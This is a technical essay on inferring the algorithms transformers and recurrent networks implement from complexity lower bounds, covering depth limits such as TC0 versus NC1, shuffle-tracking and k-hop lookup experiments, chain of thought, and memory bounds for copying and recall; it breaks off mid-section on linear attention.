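# Inferring the algorithm a neural network implements from the complexity of its task

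## The argument from a task's difficulty to a network's algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs match a body of examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network gets from input to output. To find those steps, researchers usually study the network's internal activity. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers can also start from the task, using computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. Some of its proofs establish a lower bound, an amount of some resource that every procedure for a given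 task must use on a stated kind of machine. If a network performs the task with a limited amount of that resource, the lower bound and the limit together restrict which algorithms it could be using.

This kind of reasoning predates the networks to which people now apply it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of an early kind of single-layer network. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, only if at least one of its units receives every input bit. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved similar limits for self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Hahn's strongest theorem covers "hard" attention, where each attention unit draws only on the one position that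 scores highest. One can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that they draw all of this attention, and the output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the input. Because flipping any single bit changes the parity, a hard-attention transformer must get parity wrong on some long inputs.

### Three shuffles of three objects

A small puzzle illustrates most of the argument. Three objects, A, B and C, are in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a series of shuffles. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a version with five balls ("swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5") as the standard case of state tracking, which means computing the current state of a system from the sequence of actions applied to it. Following a chess game from a list of moves and evaluating code have the same structure.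 S3 is the group of all six reorderings of three objects, and S5 is the group of all 120 reorderings of five. The word problem of such a group is to compute the product of a sequence of reorderings.

Suppose the first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, the second swaps places 2 and 3, and the third swaps places 1 and 3. Applying the shuffles in order turns ABC into BAC, then BCA, then ACB.

We can also combine the second and third shuffles before moving any object. An object in place 1 stays there during the second shuffle and moves to place 3 in the third. An object in place 2 moves to place 3 and then to place 1. An object in place 3 moves to place 2 and stays there. Together, the two shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle that sends place 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. Applying this shuffle to BAC, the row after the first shuffle, puts B in place 3, A in place 1 and C in place 2, which gives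 ACB again.

Composition is associative, so grouping the shuffles differently doesn't change the result, but changing their order can. For example, swapping places 2 and 3 first and then places 1 and 2 turns ABC into CAB instead of BCA. With three shuffles, both methods need two compositions in sequence. With four, the left-to-right method needs three in sequence, while the grouped method needs two rounds because it composes two pairs at the same time and then joins the results. With 100 shuffles, the left-to-right method needs 99 rounds and the grouped method needs 7. Combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, is called an associative scan. To get the final order, it performs as many compositions as the left-to-right method, but it reduces the depth of the computation, which is the number of compositions that must happen one after another.

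### Transformers and circuits

Depth is a transformer's scarcest resource. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in ordinary text, or one token per shuffle in the puzzle) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. A fixed stack of layers updates these vectors. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head scores every position it can draw on (in a language model, that position and the earlier ones), turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Skip connections carry the old vector past the layer, so each layer in effect adds its result to a running sum, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. A forward pass is one run of the input through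 all the layers, and it produces one prediction per position. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the depth of a forward pass grows with the number of layers and does not depend on the length of the input.

Complexity theorists study a model of computation with the same shape, the circuit, which is a loop-free arrangement of gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate compares a count with a fixed number, for instance by outputting 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism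 Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have order log n bits of precision on an input of n tokens. A single forward pass of such a transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC0. This is an architecture limit, a result that confines all networks of a given design to a stated class of functions.

Everything in TC0 also lies in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 contains more, but nobody has proved it. The word problem of S5 is NC1-complete, meaning that every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. So if the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five shuffled objects through sequences of every length in one forward pass. This limit does not apply to three objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes how the S3 problem reduces to a parity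 and a count modulo three, both of which threshold circuits compute in constant depth. The dependence on an unproved conjecture will be hard to remove because, as Hahn pointed out, showing that ordinary "soft" attention cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would settle a long-open question about circuit classes.

### The inference and its three uses

With these pieces the argument has three premises:

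1. Every procedure for the task needs at least R(n) of some resource on inputs of size n.
2. The network has at most B(n) of that resource.
3. The network performs the task.

The network's procedure therefore uses at least R(n) and at most B(n), which rules out any procedure that needs more than B(n). People draw three different conclusions from this.

If R(n) exceeds B(n), the premises contradict one another. Anyone who trusts the first two must then reject the third and conclude that the network does not solve the task in general, whatever its test scores. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, recommend this kind of refutation because it doesn't require examining the network's internals. The number of operations in a forward pass of a transformer of fixed size grows with the square of the input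 length T, so the transformer cannot solve in general a task whose fastest method takes time of order T³. In their experiments, transformers failed as inputs grew when parsing context-free grammars, as their bound predicts. They also failed at finding shortest paths and at a network-flow problem, both of which the bound permits. Training may therefore fail to produce a network that solves a task even when the task fits the budget. A failure also doesn't show that the bound caused it. When Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity, the networks could not fit even their training data, which suggests a problem with training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

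Excluding a particular algorithm requires knowing only how many layers it needs, so premise 1 plays no part. Composing 100 shuffles from left to right, at one composition per layer, takes 99 layers, so a 12-layer network is not using that method. The associative scan, which takes 7 rounds, remains possible, as does every other method that fits into 12 layers, including those nobody has thought of. The task's lower bound also excludes algorithms that do too little. If the answer depends on every shuffle, any account in which the network does not use most of them must be wrong.

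Sometimes the resource is information, and the argument then shows something about what the network must contain. Any given series of shuffles takes different starting orders to different final orders, so at every point in the sequence, the information carried forward must distinguish all six possible orders of three objects. This takes log2 6, or about 2.6 bits; five objects require log2 120, or about 6.9 bits. Altabaa and colleagues discuss the corresponding figure for majority, the task of deciding whether more than half of n bits are 1s. Here the information carried forward must distinguish every possible count of 1s so far, because for any two counts, some continuation brings one above half but not the other. This takes about log n bits. The argument doesn't determine the format or location of the information. In a transformer, later positions can draw on every earlier one, so the bits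 may be scattered among them.

### When the inference is valid

The argument holds only if the bound and the network belong to the same model of computation, and mismatches are common. In a circuit of two-input gates, the output can depend on at most 2^d inputs after d levels, so parity of n bits needs a depth of at least log2 n. That bound does not apply to threshold gates, which can compute parity in constant depth, or to transformers, where an attention head averages over all positions in a single step. Hahn's theorem on hard attention likewise does not carry over to the soft attention of working models. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Majority is hard under the theories built on hard attention, which rules out counting across the whole input, but trained transformers learned it and stayed accurate on inputs longer than any in training.

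Smaller assumptions can also reverse a result. According to the same comparison, holding numerical precision fixed instead of letting it grow with log n limits transformers to a class weaker than TC0 that cannot compute majority. Unlimited width makes the question trivial, because the network could gather the entire input at one position and leave the rest to the feedforward part. Merrill and colleagues explain that their limit on state-space models, a rival design that passes a state along the sequence, does not contradict an earlier proof that such models can simulate any recurrent network, because that proof assumed unlimited layers. The TC0 limit itself applies to one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a model that conditions on its own previous outputs falls outside their setup, so the theorem does not restrict what a language model can compute by writing out intermediate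 steps.

Even the exclusion of the left-to-right method rests on an assumption of this kind, that each layer performs only one composition. A layer might do more by using a lookup table. A table of all triples of S3 shuffles has 216 entries and would let each layer process two new shuffles at once, reducing the layers needed for 100 shuffles from 99 to 50. To fit the 100 shuffles into 12 layers, each layer would have to process nine new ones, which would take a table of 6^10 entries, or about 60 million. The exclusion therefore looks safe here, but showing this required a calculation specific to this task and network.

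The task in premise 1 must also be the task in premise 3. Lower bounds are usually worst-case results, which apply to procedures that are correct on every input of every length. A test set measures average-case success on inputs drawn from some distribution, which can be far easier to achieve. Whether a high score is evidence of state tracking therefore depends on the data. If 99 of every 100 shuffles in the data leave all the objects where they are, and each sequence has 20 shuffles, then about 82% of sequences contain no shuffle that moves an object, and a network that always outputs ABC scores at least 82%. If each shuffle is instead drawn uniformly from all six, a network that misses even one has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the final order.

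Davidovich and Ringel address the gap by measuring the computation a method needs to be right on all but a fraction δ of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Any exact algorithm whose average running time grows as T^k can be turned into such a method with a comparable running time, by stopping it after 1/δ times the average and guessing. By Markov's inequality, the cut-off affects at most a fraction δ of inputs. A task that is very hard in the worst case may therefore need little computation on typical inputs, and only a lower bound on this measure restricts a network that handles just typical inputs.

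The argument is also limited because most of these theorems are asymptotic. They hold for large enough n but don't specify how large. Hahn remarks that for any fixed limit on input length, one can build a transformer that is correct on all shorter inputs. At a single fixed size, a large enough lookup table can solve the task, and the growth rate on which complexity theory depends has no meaning. In the S5 puzzle, 12 layers are enough for 2^12 = 4,096 shuffles if each layer performs one round of the associative scan. A sequence of 100 shuffles is far below that limit, so a network that follows five objects through it does not refute the conjecture about TC0 and NC1.

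### Same outputs, different steps

Even if every condition holds, premise 3 concerns only the function that the network computes, that is, which output goes with which input. An algorithm is a particular series of steps for computing that function. The left-to-right and grouped methods give the same output on every sequence of shuffles, so no test of correct answers can distinguish them. Complexity can distinguish them when the network has enough layers for only one. A 12-layer network, for example, has enough for the grouped method's 7 steps but not for the left-to-right method's 99. When two candidate algorithms both fit, the evidence has to come from the network's internal workings.

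Most of the evidence about which algorithm a network uses comes from two techniques. One is probing, in which researchers leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier to recover some quantity from its internal activations, such as the current order of the objects from the residual stream at a given layer. If the network composed shuffles from left to right, the stretch of the sequence on which the probe succeeds would grow by about one position per layer, whereas under an associative scan it would double with each layer. The pattern a candidate algorithm would produce is called its signature. However, probing may detect information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require.

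Activation patching tests whether a network's answer depends on particular activations. Li and colleagues run a network on two sequences that differ in the first shuffle and so end in different orders. They then rerun the altered sequence, substituting activations from the original one at chosen positions and layers, and measure how far the prediction shifts back towards the original answer, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full restoration). A large shift shows that the answer depends on those activations, but not what they contribute, because, as Hu and colleagues stress, several accounts of a component's role can predict the same effect. When researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network may also partly compensate, which makes the measured effect harder to interpret. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that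 a model's agreement with a proposed algorithm does not guarantee that the model implements it. Li and colleagues accordingly treat an algorithm's signature as a necessary condition, so its absence rules the algorithm out, but a network that shows it may be running something else with the same signature.

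## Depth bounds and the algorithms they rule out

The most widely used depth bound is Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 limit. They prove it by building a threshold circuit with the same outputs as an arbitrary transformer, and the construction shows which features of the transformer the limit depends on.

### How a threshold circuit simulates attention

The proof assumes that, for an input of n tokens, each position holds c log n bits, where c is a constant. A position can therefore store a pointer to any other position, but not a copy of the whole input. A function of c log n bits has only about n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a table. The circuit has one gate to recognise each possible input and one gate for each output bit, which collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. Whatever the function is, the circuit has polynomial size and depth 3.

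Simulating an attention head at position i takes four stages. First, tables compute the scores of all positions j in parallel, each from the vectors at i and j. The circuit then adds the n scores. A second set of tables divides each score by this total and multiplies the vector at j by the result, and a second addition produces the weighted average. One more table then computes the feedforward network. Each layer therefore has three steps that use tables of depth 3 and two additions, or 9 + 2s levels, where s is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. With d layers, and 3 levels to read the input, the circuit's depth is 3 + (9 + 2s)d. Threshold gates can add n such numbers in constant depth, so the circuit's depth doesn't depend on n. Only the additions need threshold gates, because AND and OR gates alone cannot count n bits in constant depth.

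A table can hold any function, so the limit applies regardless of the weights or the formula for the attention scores. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits. Using tables also makes the circuit enormous. If each position stores 256 numbers of 16 bits each, or 4,096 bits in total, a table for a function of those bits has 2^4096 rows. This number is constant for a fixed network, so the theorem still holds, but the circuit is too large to give a useful estimate of what the network can do at a particular input length.

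*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that a proof that a problem lies outside TC0 would also prove that these transformers cannot solve it. (Strictly, this concerns "uniform" TC0, in which one program using little memory can print the circuit for every input length.) No such proof exists for tracking shuffled objects.

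### Why the number of objects matters

In 1986, David Barrington published a proof that the S5 word problem is NC1-complete, so many other tasks, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects. Li and colleagues rely on this result when they use shuffles as a model of state tracking in general.

The trick is to make shuffles compute AND. Shuffle a moves the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Shuffle b moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Because the two shuffles don't commute, doing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b doesn't return the objects to their starting places. It moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1.

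Two input bits can control this series. If the first bit is 0, shuffles that leave everything in place replace a and its reversal. If the second bit is 0, the same happens to b and its reversal. The objects end up in new places only if both bits are 1, because otherwise any remaining shuffles cancel out.

The net effect, like a and b, is a cycle through all five places. So after relabelling the places, the whole series can replace a or b in a larger series, which then computes an AND of ANDs. Negation needs only one extra fixed shuffle, which can merge with the last one in the series. A circuit of depth d becomes a series of at most 4^d shuffles, each depending on a single input bit. NC1 circuits have depth c log2 n, so the series has at most n^(2c) shuffles, a polynomial number. Every problem in NC1 therefore reduces to tracking five objects, and the conversion takes almost no computation.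 Tracking five objects is also in NC1, by the associative scan, so it is NC1-complete.

The trick fails with three objects because the series a, b, undo a, undo b always either rotates them or leaves their order unchanged. Rotations of three objects commute, so a second level of nesting always cancels. With four objects, everything cancels at the third level. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the nesting can continue indefinitely.

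Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers and order log n bits of precision could correctly track five objects through a series of rearrangements of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would convert it into constant-depth threshold circuits for the S5 word problem. Placing Barrington's rewriting in front of these circuits would give constant-depth threshold circuits for everything in NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1. Therefore, if TC0 differs from NC1, no such transformer exists.

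Both constructions are proved, and only the exclusion depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If the two classes were shown to be equal, the exclusion would no longer hold, though transformers might still fail at the task, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what they can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes deciding whether a set of if-then rules (Horn clauses) is consistent, which these transformers cannot do if TC0 differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This is a weaker assumption, since P contains NC1.

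Merrill and Sabharwal also propose the reverse inference. If a transformer trained on a supposedly hard problem generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would be an empirical hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. The hint would be weak for shuffles, since 12 layers may be enough for thousands of them whether or not the classes are equal.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved an unconditional depth bound for decoders, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, as in today's language models. The prompt lists L functions as tables and ends with a query. The network has to apply the first function, feed the result into the second, and continue up to the last. Each function after the first also takes a piece of the query as an input. The functions are listed in reverse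 order, starting with the last to be applied.

This layout prevents the network from computing useful intermediate results early. The last function's table comes before everything else, so the computation at its positions cannot depend on which entry will be needed. Composing neighbouring functions in advance doesn't help either, because the result depends on parts of the query that these positions cannot attend to. They would have to store a result for every possible query, and a narrow vector cannot hold that many.

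By the theorem, a network with L layers, H attention heads per layer, d numbers per head and p bits per number cannot compose L functions if H·d·p is at most n^(2^(−4L)). With L + 1 layers, a network whose size grows only as a power of log n can compose them. So for long enough prompts, a network with one layer fewer needs width that grows polynomially in n.

The proof treats blocks of the prompt as players who exchange limited messages, one round per layer. Layer by layer, Chen and colleagues find large sets of possible function tables that lead to exactly the same messages at the later positions. After L layers, the final position has received identical messages for a great many versions of the last function, and must give the same answer for all of them. But fixing the answer for enough different inputs fixes most of the table, so few versions can share those answers, which contradicts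 the earlier count.

The restriction to decoders is essential, because with attention in both directions about log L layers are enough for the same task. Chen and colleagues also use the one-way flow of information to avoid the open questions about circuits that Hahn identified as an obstacle.

The theorem shows that reducing a network's depth can require a large increase in its width, but it doesn't rule out any algorithm in existing networks. For a prompt of a million tokens, the threshold on H·d·p is about 2.4 with one layer and 1.06 with two, whereas a single head of 64 numbers at 16 bits has H·d·p = 1,024. With 12 layers, the prompt would need 2^(2^48) tokens for the threshold to reach 2.

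### Layers as rounds of communication

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, also count communication, but they take their bounds from massively parallel computation (MPC), an established model of distributed computing. In MPC, many machines share an input of n words, and each has memory for only about n^δ words, with δ below 1. In every round, each machine computes an arbitrary function of its own memory, then sends and receives at most as many words as its memory holds. Methods are compared by the number of rounds they take.

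A transformer's positions resemble the machines and its layers the rounds. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round MPC method, using attention to deliver the messages. The vectors must have width of order n^(4δ) log n, so the result is informative only when δ is below 1/4, since otherwise each vector could hold the entire input. Conversely, MPC can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. One group of machines holds the tokens, another computes the score for each pair of tokens, and a third relays messages between them.

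This second simulation carries lower bounds for MPC over to transformers, though the bounds again depend on a conjecture. Computer scientists believe that MPC needs on the order of log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N points from two separate cycles of N/2 points. If they are right, a transformer of moderate width needs depth that grows with log N to determine whether a graph is connected.

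The two theories differ on the S5 problem, which is to compose a sequence of shuffles of five objects. As Altabaa and colleagues note, a constant number of MPC rounds is enough for everything in NC1, including this problem. For example, if there are a million shuffles and each machine can hold about a thousand, a thousand machines can compose a thousand shuffles each, and one machine can then compose the thousand results. MPC doesn't count the computation inside a machine, so the long chains of composition there add no rounds. The TC0 argument allows each position only order log n bits, too few to store a thousand shuffles. Whether depth excludes a method for the S5 problem therefore depends on how much the network can store and compute at one position.

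### Following k pointers

K-hop lookup is the clearest case of an algorithm that looks necessary but isn't. One hop means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the token after it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the final token is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

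Taken one at a time, k hops need k lookups in sequence. Sanford and colleagues give a construction that needs far fewer:

1. In the first layer, every position reads the token just before it.
2. In the second, every position finds its own one-hop destination by looking for the latest position whose preceding token matches its own.
3. In the third, every position looks at its destination and copies the pointer stored there, which gives it a two-hop pointer.
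4. Each further layer repeats this, so the pointers cover 4 hops, then 8, then 16.

If k is not a power of two, the network combines the jumps it needs, for example 8 + 4 + 1 for 13 hops. The total is ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers. Sixteen hops take 6 layers by doubling, compared with 17 layers when the network follows one hop at a time. Doubling saves depth by doing extra work, because every position computes long jumps although the answer uses only a few of them. If the conjecture about cycles is true, the depth of a transformer that is not too wide must grow with log k, so it cannot do much better than doubling.

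Doubling works here because each position can find its own pointers from the text before it. In the function-composition task, the query at the end of the prompt prevents this, so the task needs about one layer per function.

Recurrent networks, which read the sequence once from left to right, cannot use doubling efficiently either. Sanford and colleagues proved that to follow k hops in a sequence of length N, these networks need at least k layers or a width of order N/k^6. The bound is only restrictive when N is far larger than k^6, which is 4,096 for four hops.

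### What the trained networks did

Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four symbols. They trained each network on all hop counts k up to 16 at once, using fresh random sequences throughout. The number of hops a network could handle roughly doubled with each added layer.

| Layers | Most hops, one per layer | Most hops by doubling | Hops learned with low error |
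|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 16 (the most tested) |

Sanford and colleagues describe the threshold as identical to that of their construction, but their formula allows slightly more hops than the networks seem to have learned. With three layers, errors rose quickly beyond two hops, although the doubling construction could handle three. The results for two and three layers are also compatible with an algorithm that resolves one hop per layer. The number of hops learned begins to rule out that algorithm only from four layers on.

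Even then, the exclusion is not conclusive. The vectors had 128 entries, more than the 100 tokens in the sequence, so a network might have gathered much of the input at one position and avoided the lookups. With only four symbols, the relevant earlier tokens also tend to be close by. Doubling the width and the number of heads improved performance about as much as adding a layer, so depth was evidently not the only resource that mattered.

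The attention maps provide more direct evidence. For each head, Sanford and colleagues measured how closely its attention pattern matched a jump of j hops. In a four-layer network on the 4-hop task, heads in the second and third layers matched single hops and heads in the fourth matched a jump of two, so the jumps across the three layers add up to four. In a six-layer network on a 16-hop example, the first layer attended to the preceding token and the second to the one-hop destination. The selected heads in the remaining four layers matched jumps of 1, 2, 3 and 8, whereas the construction uses 1, 2, 4 and 8. On 16 hops, the four-layer network got 61% of tokens wrong, and no head beyond the second layer matched any jump strongly.

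These patterns fit doubling much better than one hop per layer. They show where heads attend, but not whether the answer depends on that attention. Sanford and colleagues report no patching experiments to test this, and they call the match on the single 16-hop example "not conclusive".

In a smaller experiment in the same work, a six-layer network trained on only 1,000 sequences still did fairly well on three hops. Six layers are enough for three hops under either method, but the attention maps showed successive single hops in layers four, five and six, and no doubling. A four-layer network trained on the same data had only two layers of single-hop heads and did poorly on three hops. So the same architecture learned a fast method in one case and a slow one in another. Altabaa and colleagues retested the task in 2026 and had less success training networks beyond one hop.

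### One hundred actions in twelve layers

The same analysis applies to shuffles. Li and colleagues write each candidate algorithm as a rule for what every position holds after each layer, so its predictions for a 12-layer network and 100 actions are easy to calculate.

After 12 layers, a network following the left-to-right rule has the right order for the first 13 actions and nothing useful for the other 87. If it predicts the order after every action, its accuracy should therefore drop sharply after the thirteenth.

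Under the associative rule, position 100 starts with its own action and combines it with neighbouring results:

| After layer | Actions whose product position 100 holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99–100 |
| 2 | 97–100 |
| 3 | 93–100 |
| 4 | 85–100 |
| 5 | 69–100 |
| 6 | 37–100 |
| 7 | 1–100 |

It then needs only the product of actions 1 to 36, which position 36 already holds, so it finishes in the seventh round with five layers left over.

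### Changing the budget

All of this assumes a fixed number of layers and a single forward pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) examines transformers whose number of layers grows with log n. They fall inside TC1, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of logarithmic depth. TC1 contains NC1, so this bound does not rule out tracking five objects. These transformers can also decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. They find short paths first and join them into paths up to twice as long, much as they would follow pointers. NC1 circuits cannot solve this problem unless NC1 equals NL, a class that contains it.

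With d layers, the construction handles graphs of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, which is 64 points for 32 layers and 1,024 for 40. The formula guarantees nothing for 12 layers, though other constructions might do better. Doubling the size of the graph takes two more layers, so the shuffle example's count of one layer per round of the scan may be too low. If a round took two, 100 actions would need 14 layers, and a 12-layer network could not use the associative scan either.

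Padding the input with blank tokens gives the network more positions, so it can do more work in parallel, but it adds no layers. If the number of blanks is polynomial in n, the logarithm of the total length grows only by a constant factor, so Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation still applies and the network remains in TC0. Padding might help with tasks in TC0 that require more parallel work than n positions can do. If the conjecture holds, it cannot provide the depth needed to track five shuffled objects.

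Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, adds depth. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the top layer's results re-enter at the bottom. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite proved that transformers with logarithmic precision can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm this way. Chen and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that a one-layer network that writes L steps can solve a function composition task that an L-layer network of similar size cannot solve in a single pass.

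The left-to-right method becomes possible again for the 12-layer network and 100 actions if the network can write down intermediate results. The first pass composes 13 actions and writes the resulting order. Each later pass starts from the order just written and adds 12 more actions. Nine passes are enough: the first eight produce intermediate orders, and the ninth produces the answer. Excluding a sequential algorithm therefore requires knowing whether the network could write anything down, and how much.

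Lower bounds also apply to the number of written steps. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k-hop lookup, unless its size (width times heads times precision) is of order N/k^6. About log2 k layers suffice for the same task, so a task can require far fewer layers than written tokens. Sanford and colleagues leave open what happens when a network has several layers and also writes tokens. Altabaa and colleagues cite Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) and Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) for lower bounds on written steps in other specific problems.

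Such a bound constrains the number of tokens the network writes but not their content. Sanford and colleagues count a task as solved with chain of thought if some series of intermediate tokens leads to the answer, so the tokens may be in a code that no reader would recognise. But in any layer, a position can read only what other positions computed in the layers below. A chain of dependent steps longer than the network is deep must therefore pass through written tokens, because they are the only route from the top layer back to the bottom. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits and the order of five objects takes 6.9, so a single token can be enough to record that order.

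Between two written tokens, the network can use its full depth for computation that never appears in the text. In the nine-pass example, a reader would see eight of the 98 intermediate orders that the left-to-right method goes through before the answer. If the network used an associative scan instead, it could track all 100 actions in one pass, and the answer might not depend on anything it wrote along the way.

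## Memory bounds and what a network must store

Memory bounds concern how much a machine must remember about the input it has read in order to process the rest. Most have short proofs that do not depend on any conjecture about circuits. They apply most directly to machines that read their input once from left to right, as recurrent networks do.

### Counting the states a task needs

Such a machine has a finite set of states, a rule that maps the current state and the next symbol to a new state, and a rule that maps a state to an output. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) uses this definition for all models with a fixed-size memory, from older recurrent networks to state-space models. A machine with M states has log2 M bits of memory. The definition doesn't limit the number of weights or the computation per update, so a lower bound on the number of states holds regardless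 of either.

Suppose two prefixes, u and v, require different answers when the same continuation w follows them. If the machine is in the same state after u as after v, reading w takes it to the same final state, so it gives the same answer both times and is wrong once. A machine that is always right therefore needs different states for any two prefixes that some continuation separates. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, it needs no more states than this. If we group together prefixes that no continuation separates, the groups can serve as the states of a correct machine.

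For five shuffled objects there are 120 groups, one per order, however long the series is, which gives the 6.9 bits mentioned earlier. If the task is only to say where object A ends up, there are five groups and 2.3 bits are enough, because A's next place depends only on its current place. A network that answers this question perfectly does not need to store the positions of the other four objects.

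A machine that computes majority needs a separate state for every possible count of 1s so far. On 1,000 bits, for example, counts of 200 and 230 at the halfway point need different states, because 271 more 1s would bring only the second count above 500. The first 500 bits can contain anywhere from 0 to 500 1s, so the machine needs at least 501 states, or about 9 bits of memory.

Copying requires far more memory. There are k^n strings of n symbols from an alphabet of k, and each requires a different output, so the machine needs n log2 k bits. Once the input ends, each state leads to exactly one output string, so a machine with M states can copy at most M of the k^n strings. If its memory is one bit too small, it fails on at least half of the strings, and if it is ten bits too small, on at least 99.9%. This bound limits average scores on random strings, which worst-case bounds usually do not,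 so a high score is direct evidence of storage.

| Task with 1,000 input symbols | Memory for one left-to-right pass | Depth with threshold gates |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 6.9 bits | Grows with input length, if TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Majority | About 9 bits | One gate |
| Copying random letters | About 4,700 bits | None, since each output is one of the inputs |

Memory and depth bounds support different inferences because tasks differ in which resource they need. Tracking shuffles takes little memory but a lot of depth. If a 12-layer transformer tracks 100 shuffles, the depth bound rules out applying them one at a time from left to right, but the memory bound rules out almost nothing, because the current arrangement takes only 7 bits to store. Copying takes little depth but a lot of memory, so a recurrent network that copies 1,000 random letters must hold the whole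 string in its state, in some encoding.

### Looking up one item in a list

Finding one item in a list can require as much memory as copying the list. In the standard proof, Alice has a list of n bits and sends Bob a single message. Bob has a position in the list and must name the bit there. If the message has fewer than n bits, there are fewer messages than lists, so two different lists produce the same message. Those lists differ at some position. When Bob has that position, he gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong for one.

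The players could use a left-to-right machine by having Alice run it on her list and send Bob its state, so the machine needs n bits of memory too. If Bob only has to be right 90% of the time on random lists and positions, the message must still be at least 0.53n bits long, by Fano's inequality.

The bound depends on the list coming first. If the machine gets the position before the list, it only has to count up to that position and keep one bit, which takes about log2 n bits. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on both versions of a similar task, where the model gets a string and a short key taken from it and must output the letters that follow the key. The training strings had at most 30 letters. With the key at the end, transformers lost little accuracy on strings of up to 100 letters, but the recurrent models did poorly beyond the training lengths. With the key at the beginning, the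 recurrent models were perfect on longer strings and beat two of the transformer variants.

This comparison changes the memory requirement and little else, so it is good evidence that the need to store the string causes the difficulty. It doesn't show that the recurrent models ran out of memory, since a string of 100 letters takes 470 bits and a state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits.

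### Copying and recall in trained recurrent models

Experiments on copying show the same gap between need and capacity. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, with about 160 million weights each. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned to copy with about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In a test of length generalization, all the models first learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and one transformer variant stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

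Pretrained language models differed in the same way. The smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, was better at looking up a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary text, which makes it harder to compress, the largest Mamba model failed to copy any string of 300 tokens correctly. They acknowledge that the large recurrent models had enough bits to store these inputs, and attribute the gap to an architectural bias that makes copying easier for transformers.

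*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) separates capacity from training more carefully. Linear attention is a recurrent design whose state is a matrix. For each token, the network computes a key vector and a value vector and adds their product to the matrix. To recall a value, it multiplies the matrix by a query that resembles the key. Different keys overlap, so stored pairs interfere with one another.

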